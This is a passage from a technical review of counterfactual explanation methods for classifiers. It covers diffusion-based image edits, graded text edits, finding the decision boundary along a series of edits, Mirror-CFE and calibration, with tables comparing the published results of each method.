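*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME. Each time DiME needs a gradient, it runs the diffusion model from the current noisy picture to a clean one, gives the clean one to the classifier, then returns to the noisy picture and takes one guided step. Computing the gradient back through the whole denoising chain would take too much memory, so DiME takes the gradient at the clean picture and divides it by √α, as if the noisy picture were the clean one multiplied by √α with fixed noise added. Its edits start 60 steps from a clean picture, so one attempt takes about 60 + 59 + … + 1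 = 1,830 denoising steps. If the class doesn't flip, DiME gives the classifier more weight in the guidance and starts again, for up to three attempts.

DVCE, which Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) described in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, replaces the full denoising with an estimate. The diffusion model predicts the noise ε̂ in the current picture, and subtracting it gives

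x̂ = (z − √(1 − α) · ε̂) / √α

This takes one step instead of dozens. But with an ordinary classifier, the edits were so small that they resembled adversarial changes. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, whose gradients correspond better to visible features. If the angle between the two classifiers' gradients exceeds a fixed limit, DVCE rotates the second classifier's gradient until it is within that limit.

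This makes the pictures better but the explanation harder to interpret. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle while generating counterfactuals for 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the rotation was almost always necessary. A direction 60° away from the classifier's gradient has a component of 0.5 along that gradient and a component of 0.87 at right angles to it, which comes from the helper. Following this direction still raises the classifier's score, but much of the visible change may reflect what the helper has learned. An article on the website Machine Learning for Science describes a DVCE edit toward the class "bee" that added flowers but no bees. The training pictures of bees contained many flowers, so the classifier may well rely on them, but we can't rule out from the edit alone that the flowers came from the helper.

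ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) presented in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, edits a clean picture and uses the diffusion model only as a filter. Before each call to the classifier, ACE adds a little noise to the picture and then denoises it, which removes the fine patterns that adversarial attacks exploit. On the smaller face images, the filter uses only 5 of 50 denoising steps, few enough to compute the gradient through all of them, so ACE needs neither DiME's approximation nor a second classifier. After 50 rounds, ACE finds the regions that changed most and restores the rest of the query.

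All three methods return a single picture, the endpoint.

### Faster and more local edits in 2026

Two methods from the Technical University of Denmark achieved some of the best reported results of 2026. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) combines DiME with the one-step estimate of the clean picture. On its own, this change flipped only 55% of decisions on smiles and raised the FID from 3 to 96. Making the guidance eight times as strong flipped every decision, but the FID was still 16. *MaskDiME* therefore adds a mask, recomputed at every step, that allows changes only where the classifier's gradient is largest. For smiles, the mask covers roughly 5% of the pixels before it is widened slightly. With the mask, the FID fell to 0.7 and every decision still flipped.

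*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level and refines the same noisy picture up to 15 times. A generator trained to turn this into a clean picture in one step gives the classifier a good image every time. FiRe stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. In a simplified version without masks, keeping the noise level fixed flipped 95% of decisions, compared with 90% when the level fell step by step, and produced more realistic pictures.

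The next table gives Zeng and colleagues' results for smiles on CelebA-HQ, a version of CelebA with larger pictures. Besides DiME, ACE and MaskDiME, it includes RCSB, which edits only selected regions. Face similarity is the score used in the face verification test before any cut-off is applied, and its maximum is 1. The fourth column gives the average number of the 40 labelled attributes that changed, according to a separate network.

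| Method | Decisions flipped | Face similarity | Attributes changed | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 2.63 | 18.1 |
| ACE (L1 version) | 95.0% | 0.89 | 1.56 | 3.2 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 3.0 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.5 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 2.0 |

The newer methods are now so close on flip rate and similarity that computing time and memory may matter more. MaskDiME is over 30 times faster than DiME, about as expected from replacing 1,830 denoising steps with 60. It also needs no training if a suitable diffusion model exists, and uses about a tenth of the memory of ACE or RCSB. FiRe is about three times faster than MaskDiME, generating 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, but its generator took 20.4 hours to train on CelebA, using four graphics processors. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 pictures, so someone would have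 to make nearly 100,000 counterfactuals before the faster generation made up for the training time. However, the same generator can be used with every classifier on that dataset, and its pictures are slightly more realistic.

Faces are an easier test than ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Guo and colleagues compared methods on turning ImageNet's sorrel horses into zebras and the reverse. MaskDiME flipped the classifier's decision 99.7% of the time, DVCE 57.8%, the L1 version of ACE 47% and DiME never. RCSB flipped 94.7%, and its pictures were much more realistic than MaskDiME's (an FID of 8 against 32.5).

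Flip rates also vary between papers that test the same method. For age on CelebA-HQ, Zeng and colleagues report 95% for ACE, while *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports 63.45%. Differences of a percentage point or two between methods therefore mean little unless the same team tested both methods in the same setting.

A method can also have a high flip rate even if few of its flips work on a similar classifier. Bender and colleagues trained a copy of each classifier, starting from different weights, to imitate the original, and checked whether the counterfactuals flipped the copy too. In one test, they added a small copyright tag to face pictures so that it correlated with smiling. DiME flipped the original classifier's decision for 88.5% of the queries, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy, or about 11% of all queries.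 The other changes did flip the original classifier, but they probably depend on quirks of its particular weights.

The paper's own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier. It flipped 94% of the decisions in this test, and every flip carried over. On ordinary smiles, however, ACE flipped 99% of the decisions and 98% of those flips carried over, compared with 81% and 92.6% for the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. A new smoothed copy also has to be trained for each classifier, which loses part of the advantage over progressive exaggeration. The method can return a second, different counterfactual, which helps when a classifier responds to more than one kind of evidence, but the two are alternatives and don't form a series.

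*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) steers a large pretrained image generator in its compressed latent space, and *MedDiME* (2026) moves masked guidance into the latent space for medical images. *CounterFlow* (2026) instead trains a separate model for each fixed classifier to move a query toward a target class, and tests it on handwritten digits and small photographs. All three return an endpoint rather than a series. For tables such as loan records, *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) applies diffusion directly to the columns. It uses a preset number of steps, so its run time is predictable.

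### Turning endpoints into a series

The simplest way to get several pictures from a diffusion method is to run it repeatedly with a different noise level or guidance strength. Varying the noise level works poorly, however. When Zeng and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of flipped decisions rose from 87.3% to 99.9% and the FID fell from 5.4 to 2.0. Raising it further to 0.6 and 0.8 left the share of flipped decisions at 99.9% but made the pictures worse, with FIDs of 8.1 and 12.6.

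Guidance strength is more closely tied to the score. Oueslati and colleagues made series by raising the weight of their intervention and plotted the flip rate against the distance from the query. At every flip rate, their method's images stayed closer to the query than those from a latent version of DVCE. As the DVCE version approached a flip rate of 100%, its images deteriorated sharply, and some smiles had glowing teeth.

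Each run should start from the same random noise, because otherwise random differences between frames would mix with the effect of stronger guidance. When Guo and colleagues varied only the noise, DiME's results for a single query differed considerably, often in the background. The frames are ordered by guidance strength, so even with fixed noise, someone still has to check that the scores rise in the same order.

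Another option is to save the intermediate pictures from one run, but in most diffusion methods these pictures differ in noise level as well as in class. FiRe suits this better because its noise level stays fixed and it produces a clean picture with a score at every refinement. Zeng and colleagues return only the last picture, but keeping the earlier ones would take almost no extra work. Their results also suggest stopping soon after the picture crosses the decision boundary. Without early stopping, FiRe flipped no more decisions, but the average number of changed attributes rose from 1.22 to 1.42.

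To produce a series with chosen scores, the search has to target a number instead of a class. Ha and Bender (2025) did this in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, using a network that estimates a person's age. They started from a face with a predicted age of 20 and requested ages of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80. For each one, the search minimised the squared difference between the predicted and requested ages, and was meant to stop once they differed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same search could target a classifier's logit instead of an age. When it succeeds, it controls the score far better than progressive exaggeration did on CelebA, but it has to start again for each frame.

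Ha and Bender compared two versions. One adapted ACE and edited pixels, mostly changing the texture of the skin. The other edited the code of a diffusion autoencoder, which stores the general content of a picture separately from its fine detail. The diffusion version also changed the shape of the face and preserved the person less well. A face recognition network matched 80% of its pictures to their queries, compared with 93% for the pixel version. But a second age estimator agreed more closely with the diffusion version, with an average difference of 0.18 instead of 0.26, so more of the pixel version's effect seems to have been specific to one network.

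In the latent series, the most noticeable change between ages 20 and 40 was an earring. Wrinkles and a different jaw became important by 60. The search for each age starts from the same query, so a change at 40 may not appear at 60. Ha and Bender noticed that their latent method often added glasses to make people look older. When they used a separate image editor to put glasses on several faces, the predicted age rose by seven years on average.

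### Grading changes to a sentence

Words can't be partly inserted, so a series of text edits has to move in discrete steps. The steps can vary the number of edits, the strength of the words, or both. The table below shows such a series for one restaurant review, with invented scores from a classifier that separates positive from negative reviews.

| Sentence | Words changed | Positive score |
| --- | --- | --- |
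| The soup was excellent and the waiter was kind. | 0 | 0.97 |
| The soup was good and the waiter was kind. | 1 | 0.93 |
| The soup was passable and the waiter was kind. | 1 | 0.70 |
| The soup was bland and the waiter was kind. | 1 | 0.41 |
| The soup was bland and the waiter was rude. | 2 | 0.06 |

The decision flips between "passable" and "bland". No sentence scores exactly 0.5, and there may be no English word that would produce that score. The order of the edits also affects the result. If "rude" came first and the excellent soup then scored 0.62, the decision would flip only when the soup changed, and the waiter's manners would seem not to matter. Five edits can be made in 120 different orders, so a fair researcher would either try several or explain how they chose one.

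The usual measure of closeness is edit distance, the smallest number of replacements, deletions and insertions that turn one text into the other, often divided by the length. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses it in this form, and also checks what share of the edits fall on words that people had marked as evidence. In the review, using "good", "passable" or "bland" takes one replacement in nine words, so all three versions have a distance of 0.11. Edit distance can order a series by the number of edits, but it doesn't measure how strong a word is.

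*iFlip* (2026) measures how close two sentences are by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Two edited sentences can differ on this measure even when their edit distance from the original is the same. *iFlip* also measures fluency by how well the language model GPT-2 predicts the text. Fluency is a particular problem for sentences in the middle of a series. "The soup was bland and the waiter was kind" would sound more natural with "but", but that correction would be another edit and might change the classifier's output.

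iFlip improves its counterfactuals over several rounds of feedback. The drafts could form a series, but they would be in order of attempt, and a later draft could easily score closer to the original class than an earlier one. Its flip rate, like its closeness measure, compares only the query with the finished text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds that a high flip rate and a small edit distance don't establish that people can use an explanation to anticipate what a model will do.

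*Truth or Twist?* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly use the same language model to write counterfactuals and to judge whether the label has flipped. An explanation of a particular classifier has to use that classifier's own scores, whichever model wrote the sentences.

### Comparing the methods

The table summarises what each family of methods requires from the classifier and how well it can target a score. The latent search row covers both xGEM, which targets a class, and Ha and Bender's latent method, which targets a value.

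| Family | Classifier access | Training cost | Control of the score | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained generator (progressive exaggeration) | Gradients during training | New generator for each classifier | Requested bin, often missed; ordered series | Small details disappear |
| Straight latent line (Latent Shift) | One gradient per query | One autoencoder for many classifiers | Indirect, through λ; ordered series | Copying the query already changes its score |
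| Step-by-step latent search | Gradient at every step | One generator for many classifiers | Class or requested value; a series if someone saves the steps or requests several values | Broad changes, sometimes to the person's identity |
| Guided diffusion (DiME, DVCE, MaskDiME, FiRe) | Gradient at every step | Often none; hours per dataset for FiRe | Target class or stopping threshold; endpoint | Fragile flips, or influence from a helper network |
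| Filtered attack (ACE) | Gradient through the filter at every step | None if a diffusion model exists | Target class; endpoint | Few flips on harder tasks, or changes too faint to interpret |
| Graded text edits | Scores are enough | Often none with an existing language model | Uneven jumps; ordered series if someone scores each edit | Result depends on the order of edits |

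## Locating the decision boundary along a series

A series contains a limited number of pictures, so the crossing point usually lies between two of them. If the method can generate intermediate pictures, a few more calls to the classifier will locate the point more precisely.

### Bracketing and bisecting the flip

The procedure is much the same for every method that produces a series:

1. Run each finished picture through the classifier and record the score it actually gets, which may differ from the requested one.
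2. Find two neighbouring pictures with different predicted classes. The flip lies between them.
3. Make the picture halfway between the two, score it, and keep the half of the interval that still contains the flip. Repeat until the interval is small enough.
4. Score the whole series again with smaller steps, to check for other crossings.

"Halfway" means halfway in the setting that controls the series, such as λ in Latent Shift or the guidance strength in a diffusion method. Averaging the pixels of two pictures would give a double exposure. Ten halvings shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original width. Progressive exaggeration has no setting between neighbouring bins, so it can't go beyond the second step. A text series often can't either, because there may be no word between "passable" and "bland". In these cases the best available answer is the pair of neighbours with their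 scores.

Bisection returns only one crossing even if the interval contains three, and two crossings between neighbouring inputs of the same class go unnoticed. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, plotted the scores of a network that told ships from planes along straight lines between photographs. Most lines between the two classes crossed the boundary once, but some crossed it several times. Multiple crossings were more common when the photographs came from the test set. They also joined every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 11% of those lines left the "ship" class on the way. A straight line between two photographs passes through blends that no camera would produce, so a series from a good generator may cross the boundary less often, but this still has to be checked for each series.

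How small should the steps be? Suppose the logit can't change by more than L per unit of distance. Two neighbours a distance h apart, with logits z₁ and z₂ of the same sign, can hide a crossing only if

|z₁| + |z₂| ≤ L · h

because the logit would have to fall to zero and come back. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest using L, known as the Lipschitz constant, to choose the step size. For deep networks, though, the values of L that anyone can prove are usually far larger than the slopes that occur in practice, and the rule would then demand an enormous number of steps. It is more practical to double the number of steps and see whether a new crossing appears. For comparison, Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, scored 160 evenly spaced points along each route before bisecting, for a total of 189 calls to the classifier. Even this search misses a pair of crossings that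 falls between two grid points.

### Why the crossing depends on the route

A query has no single crossing point, since another route will meet the boundary somewhere else. With the curved logit used earlier, 2a + b² − 4, and the query (1, 0.5), four routes give four answers:

| Route | Crossing point | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the nearest boundary point | (1.50, 1.00) | 0.71 |
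| Along the gradient at the query | (1.66, 0.83) | 0.73 |
| Changing a only | (1.88, 0.50) | 0.88 |
| Changing b only | (1.00, 1.41) | 0.91 |

The gradient route is only slightly longer than the shortest one, but it changes *a* twice as much as *b*, while the shortest route changes both equally.

*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to estimate which direction of change leads from a picture to the decision boundary. The method takes the training pictures of the other class that are closest to the query picture, up to 1,000 in the experiment with artificial pictures of flowers. In the latent space of a variational autoencoder, it uses bisection to find where the line from the query to each of these pictures crosses the boundary, and keeps the nearest crossing. It then fits a linear model to the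 classifier's decisions around that crossing, which gives the direction. Over 50 test pictures of flowers, following this direction led to the boundary after an average latent distance of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the directions from two other explanation methods and 1.8 for the direction of a single linear model for the whole dataset. On celebrity faces, the method had almost no advantage over one of the two other methods (2.0 against 2.1).

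The distance to any boundary crossing that a search finds is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. Computing the nearest crossing exactly is generally intractable for deep networks, according to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which also points out that the distance to the boundary depends heavily on direction. Photographs tend to lie very close to the boundary in the worst direction, yet networks mostly withstand random noise. Searching along a line to a real example of the other class, as Vlassopoulos and colleagues do, takes little compute and reliably finds a boundary point. But as *The Missing Margin* (2023) notes, this method isn't designed to find the nearest one.

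The distance to the end of a series can be a poor estimate of the distance to the crossing. In one of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's examples, a standard adversarial search returned an image 0.494 from the query. The line to that image crossed the boundary much earlier, and their own search found a crossing at 0.178.

### Distances in pixels, latent space and feature space

Comparing how close two queries are to the boundary requires choosing a space to measure distance in. Pixel distance is often a bad choice because, as Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out, a slight movement of an object or a change in lighting alters many pixels without changing anything a viewer cares about. Latent distance depends on how the autoencoder arranges its codes. Feature space, where the classifier's last layer defines the boundary, leaves out much of the information the classifier doesn't use.

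These measures can rank queries differently. Suppose one X-ray needs faint cloudiness across both lungs before the classifier detects disease, and another needs a small bright spot. The first requires changes to far more pixels, but it may be closer to the decision boundary in feature space if the classifier's features respond strongly to cloudiness.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how well two of these rankings agree. They ranked images by distance to the boundary in input space, estimated with an adversarial attack, and by the gap between the two largest logits, which approximates the distance in feature space. The rank correlation reached 0.86, meaning that the two rankings put about 93% of image pairs in the same order, but it was clearly weaker for two of the classifiers. All the classifiers had been trained to resist adversarial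 changes. Ordinary classifiers may not show the same agreement, because nearly every image is so close to their boundary in input space that ranking by that distance may mean little.

Comparing distances between classifiers is harder. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) explains that someone can scale one layer of such a network up and the next one down without affecting any classification, but this changes distances measured in the first layer's output. Pixel distances don't have this problem, but they depend on which directions the search may use. In *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the average rank correlation between a network's mean distance to the boundary and its test accuracy was 0.24 with an unrestricted search and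 0.66 with a restricted one.

### Mirror-CFE

Most of the methods so far find the boundary by trial and error. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) introduces Mirror-CFE, which computes the boundary's position in feature space and then generates images to match.

The method relies on the last layer of a typical image classifier being linear. The earlier layers turn a picture into a feature vector z, and the last layer gives each class a logit by multiplying z by that class's weights and adding a constant. For a source class s and a target class t, the difference between their logits is

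w · z + c, with w = W_t − W_s and c = b_t − b_s

The two classes tie where this is zero. However twisted the boundary may be in pixel space, in feature space it is a flat plane at right angles to w. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the plane as a mirror. A step factor k moves the query's features z_s straight toward it and out the other side:

z_k = z_s − 2k · (w · z_s + c) / ‖w‖² · w

At k = 0.5 the point z_k lies on the decision plane, and at k = 1 it is the query's mirror image, with the probabilities of the two classes swapped. The logit difference at z_k is (1 − 2k) times the original difference, so the intended score at every step is known in advance.

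We can check the formula on the toy classifier from the beginning. Its query (1, 0) has a logit of −2, and the squared norm of its weights (2, 1) is 5. At k = 0.5 the formula gives (1, 0) + 0.4 · (2, 1) = (1.8, 0.4), which is exactly on the boundary. At k = 1 it gives (2.6, 0.8), which has a logit of 2.

The paper's Equation 1 instead multiplies by the unit vector w/‖w‖, which divides by the norm only once. With the toy numbers, k = 0.5 gives about (2.79, 0.89), with a logit of 2.47, well past the boundary. The two versions agree only if w has length 1. The paper describes k = 0.5 as the projection and k = 1 as the reflection, which fits only the version with the squared norm, so the printed equation probably has a typo or assumes normalised weights. Anyone implementing the method should use the squared norm.

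With more than two classes, a third class may have a higher probability at the point where the first two are equally probable. In this multi-class case, Mirror-CFE uses numerical optimisation to look for a feature vector that swaps the logits of the source and target classes and leaves the other logits unchanged, and moves in a straight line toward that vector. At the midpoint, the source and target classes should still have equal probabilities, but below 0.5.

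#### From features back to pictures

Chowdhury and colleagues train a generator to turn a point in feature space into a picture, using the classifier itself, with its weights fixed, as the encoder. As in progressive exaggeration, training uses a discriminator, a reconstruction loss and a KL loss, which here compares the picture's class probabilities with those calculated for z_k. Another loss measures how far the picture's features, as computed by the classifier, are from z_k.

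The team first penalised the pixel distance between the picture and its query, but the generator learned to return the query with invisible noise that flipped the class. These adversarial images met every other requirement, so the team replaced the penalty with a triangulation loss. For a real picture x_t of the target class with features z_t, this loss asks for

|x_k − x_t| / |x_s − x_k| ≈ ‖z_k − z_t‖ / ‖z_s − z_k‖

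where x_s is the query and x_k the generated picture. Suppose z_k is twice as far from z_t as from the query's features, and the generated picture has a pixel distance of 100 from x_t. Its pixel distance from the query should then be about 50, and with the team's tolerance of 20%, anything from 40 to 60 costs nothing. A near copy of the query would have a distance close to 0 and a large loss. Before the crossing, the loss uses real pictures of the source class instead.

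The evidence for this loss is weaker than the argument for it. On pictures of clothing, 96% of mirror images kept the target class after blurring when the loss was used, compared with 92% when it was removed. For pictures earlier in the series, the share was over 99% with or without it.

Features from the last layer also lack fine detail, so for larger pictures the generator receives edited features from earlier layers of the classifier, inside a mask that widens as k increases. When the features were not edited, the generator mostly copied the query, and only 3% of face pictures reached the target class. Because the mask is designed to widen, changes tend to spread outward over a series.

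#### Results on four datasets

The team tested Mirror-CFE on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), blood cells (Blood-MNIST) and faces with open or closed mouths (CelebA-HQ). The table compares two Mirror-CFE pictures, the first to flip class and the mirror image, with those from C3LT, an earlier method that alters the codes of a pretrained generator. Blurring should destroy fine adversarial patterns, so a large drop after blurring suggests an adversarial change.

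| Dataset | Picture | Flipped | Flipped after blur | Pixel change | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | First flip | 100% | 99% | 0.16 | 3.3 |
| MNIST | Mirror image | 100% | 99% | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| MNIST | C3LT | 100% | 79% | 0.17 | 9.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | First flip | 99% | 99% | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mirror image | 99% | 96% | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | C3LT | 100% | 87% | 0.32 | 11.6 |
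| Blood-MNIST | First flip | 99% | 99% | 0.05 | 86.0 |
| Blood-MNIST | Mirror image | 99% | 98% | 0.14 | 132.9 |
| Blood-MNIST | C3LT | 99% | 99% | 0.16 | 96.0 |
| CelebA-HQ | First flip | 94% | 87% | 0.08 | 8.8 |
| CelebA-HQ | Mirror image | 94% | 89% | 0.08 | 9.0 |
| CelebA-HQ | C3LT | 100% | 81% | 0.21 | 35.3 |

Mirror-CFE mostly does better than C3LT, although it flips fewer faces and its mirror images of blood cells are less realistic. However, the blur test misses some adversarial flips. Among the examples shown, the team describes the first flips for blood cells and for two of the three clothing pairs as adversarial, even though 99% of first flips on these datasets survived blurring. In these examples, the classifier's decision changes before a person can see a meaningful difference, and the visible features appear later, on the way to the mirror image. The image at the boundary may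 therefore not show a viewer what caused the flip.

The generated pictures may also cross the decision boundary at a different k from the features. On average, the obtained probability differed from the intended one by 0.014 for digits, 0.024 for clothing and 0.015 for blood cells. These differences are small, but that is easier to achieve with a very confident classifier. If a query has a logit of −10, the intended probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only from about k = 0.39 to k = 0.61, and is close to 0 or 1 in the rest of the series. An average over all k may therefore hide larger errors around the crossing. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a 4 for a 9, and its confidence in the 4 rose sharply only near k = 0.8, when the top of the digit bent upwards. Bisecting on k with the classifier's scores for the generated pictures would show where they cross.

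The method needs a classifier that averages its last feature map over the whole image before the final layer. Few transformers do this, so Chowdhury and colleagues would have to adapt the mask for transformers.

### Estimating the distance from one gradient

A single gradient gives a quick estimate of the distance to the boundary, without a search:

d ≈ |g| / ‖∇g‖

Here g is the gap between the top two logits, and ‖∇g‖ is how fast the gap changes per unit of distance in the steepest direction. For a linear two-class classifier, g is the logit and the estimate is exact. For the toy query, the estimate is 2 / √5 = 0.89.

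The estimate changes if g is not a gap between logits. For the toy classifier, using the probability's distance from 0.5 as the gap gives 0.38 / 0.23, or about 1.6, nearly twice the true distance. Yueksel proves that rescaling the score can give the estimate any positive value without changing any decision or the location of the crossing.

Even with logits, the estimate assumes that the slope at the query continues all the way to the boundary. For the curved classifier and the query (1, 0.5), it gives 0.78, although the crossing in that direction is at 0.73, because the logit rises faster as b grows. If the logit flattened out on the way, the estimate would be too short. When the distance is small enough, the error is roughly

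κ · d² / (2‖∇g‖)

where κ is the curvature of the score along the route, positive if the score bends upward toward the boundary. Here κ is 0.4, which gives an error of 0.05. Doubling the distance makes the error about four times as large, so the estimate is most trustworthy for queries that are already close to the boundary.

Yueksel tested this for recourse, where a rejected applicant wants to know how much to change. Across 80 small networks, the share of applicants who were accepted after a step of the estimated length closely followed the share with κ of at least zero (correlation 0.985). On a deep network for faces, however, the corresponding shares differed by 35 percentage points, so the sign of the curvature at the query is a poor guide to whether the step crosses the boundary in the kind of classifier that most image series are used to explain.

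For their ship and plane network, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the estimate was about half the true distance for the images closest to the boundary and sometimes less than a twentieth for those further away. Searching along the same gradient direction worked much better. The crossing was on average only 1.06 times as far away as the nearest one they could find, although 7% of the searches left the range of valid images before reaching the boundary. The gradient often pointed well away from the nearest boundary point, so an accurate distance didn't guarantee the right mix of features, as in the table of routes.

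*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) gives a more favourable result. The estimate was typically accurate in small ReLU networks and improved as the networks got wider. But the test used only points between two similar decision boundaries, where the distances were probably short, so the two results are compatible.

There is little reason to rely on the estimate for a single series. In Yueksel's tests, a step of the estimated length reached the boundary for 77% of applicants on average. Adding one score at the end of that step, with a safety margin learned from other cases, raised this to 96%. The search with 189 calls always reached the boundary. The estimate is more useful for comparing thousands of queries.

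### Flips with and without nearby data

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues made such a comparison in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (June 2026). They froze pretrained encoders, which turn pictures or text into feature vectors, and trained a linear last layer, or head, on top of each. With a linear head, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary with the second-ranked class is exact.

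Each query then got the same search in feature space, limited to a fixed radius around the query. The search took small steps that raised the logit of the second-ranked class, and stopped when the predicted class changed or it reached the step limit. Within each dataset, the radius, step size and step limit were the same for every model. The table shows the pair of encoders with the closest accuracy on each dataset.

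| Dataset | Encoders | Accuracy gap | Gap in flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 53 points |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.00 | 19 points |
| MNIST | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 65 points |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 27 points |
| Film posters with plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 15 points |

On MNIST, two models whose accuracy differed by one percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the search flipped the class. Some of this gap may arise because encoders can produce feature vectors of very different lengths, so a search radius that is large for one may be tiny for another. Gemou and colleagues varied the search settings and found that the models' ranking mostly stayed the same, though the radius and step size affected it more than the choice of optimiser did.

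Training several heads on the same encoder avoided the problem of units, because every head received identical feature vectors. For film reviews with BERT, the flip rate varied by 33 points between heads whose accuracy was equal to two decimal places. For MNIST, it varied by 12 to 26 points, depending on the encoder. However, the length of the search steps still depended on the size of each head's weights, so a head with smaller weights could run out of steps before reaching a boundary in the same place. The flip rates show real differences in what a fixed search finds, but they may overstate how far the boundary moved.

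Gemou and colleagues also examined whether the flips ended up near real data. They measured local data support by the distance from a point to its 20th nearest real example of the target class, so a smaller distance means better support. They then divided the results into supported flips, unsupported flips and searches that never flipped. Models with more flips generally also had more supported flips. Chest X-rays had comparatively few supported flips and many failed searches, perhaps because the two classes look so alike.

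Distance to the boundary predicted a model's flip rate much better than the model's accuracy did, and adding local data support improved the prediction further. In one MNIST example, the ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and ended at a distance of 11.3 from nearby examples of 3s. A search that also favoured data support succeeded and ended at a distance of 6.1. That search also adapted its step size and radius to the dataset, so the support term may not account for the whole improvement.

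One can compute the same distance at every step of a series. If the distance grows steadily as the series approaches the crossing, the boundary lies in a region with few training examples of the target class, and its exact position there is probably rather arbitrary. Having training examples nearby in feature space doesn't guarantee a realistic picture, and Gemou and colleagues generated no pictures.

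### When a probability of 0.5 isn't halfway

In a calibrated classifier, about 75% of the cases with a score of 0.75 really belong to the class. Deep networks often aren't calibrated, and without calibration the crossing at 0.5 can't be read as the place where the evidence for the two classes is equally strong, and a picture with a score of 0.75 can't be described as three-quarters of the way to disease.

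If a classifier is overconfident, so that all its logits are twice as large as they should be, halving them corrects the probabilities. The point where the probability crosses 0.5 stays the same, but a picture that scored 0.85, the score at which FiRe stops, should have scored 0.70. If the logits are also too high by a constant, the crossing point moves. For example, if the toy classifier's logits are all too high by 1, the calibrated probability is 0.5 at (2.2, 0.6), one step after the decision flips.

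Platt scaling, a common way to turn a classifier's raw scores into calibrated probabilities, allows both kinds of correction. Vlassopoulos and colleagues mention that it can move the boundary, although 99.8% of decisions stayed the same in their test on simple two-dimensional data. They prefer explanations that depend only on the boundary. Someone refused a mortgage, they argue, may not care what would have lowered their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably does care what would have changed the decision. This is a good reason to report the original crossing even when the probabilities are wrong. However, the probabilities matter to a doctor who wants to see a disease at medium severity.

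Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, built calibration into the search. Their method, TraCE, compresses chest X-rays into codes of 100 numbers and trains two networks on the codes. One predicts the logits ŷ and the other a margin δ around them. Training adjusts the margins so that the interval from ŷ − δ to ŷ + δ contains the true value in 90% of cases. For a query with code z, TraCE then looks for a new code z′ that minimises

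η₁ · ‖z − z′‖² + η₂ · L + η₃ · δ

The first term keeps the new code close to the query. L penalizes target values that fall outside the interval or too near its edge, and the last term discourages wide intervals, which would contain almost any target. Lowering η₁ step by step from 0.5 to 0.05 produces the series by letting the code move further from the query. In the published examples, images of healthy lungs grew cloudier as the probability of an abnormality rose.

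On 500 test images, 87% of TraCE's counterfactuals reached the target class, compared with 68% for a version without calibration and 80% for an average of five separately trained networks, another way to account for uncertainty. TraCE and the uncalibrated version made similar amounts of change in latent space, and TraCE's images were more realistic.

These results suggest that calibration makes counterfactual searches more successful, but they don't directly test whether 0.5 is in the right place. Each version trained its own classifier, so TraCE can't correct the probabilities of a classifier that a hospital already uses. Calibration on real X-rays also may not carry over to the pictures in the middle of a series. If most patients in the data are clearly healthy or ill, there are few real cases near 0.5 for checking the scores of those pictures.

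## Identifying the features that move the score

By the time a series reaches its crossing point, several things in the picture have usually changed. Suppose that as a face starts to smile, its mouth widens, its cheeks rise and its hair gets lighter. The classifier may respond only to the mouth. The generator may have raised the cheeks because it learned that they nearly always rise when a mouth widens, and it may have lightened the hair by accident. A viewer can't tell from the pictures alone which change moved the score. Most methods for finding the important features have the same difficulty, because they begin by recording what changed.

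### Difference maps

The simplest way to record what changes across a series is to subtract one end from the other. For each query, *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* generated one picture with a requested score of 0 and one with a requested score of 1, took the absolute difference at every pixel, and scaled the result to run from 0 to 1. Bright areas in this difference map mark where the two pictures differ most.

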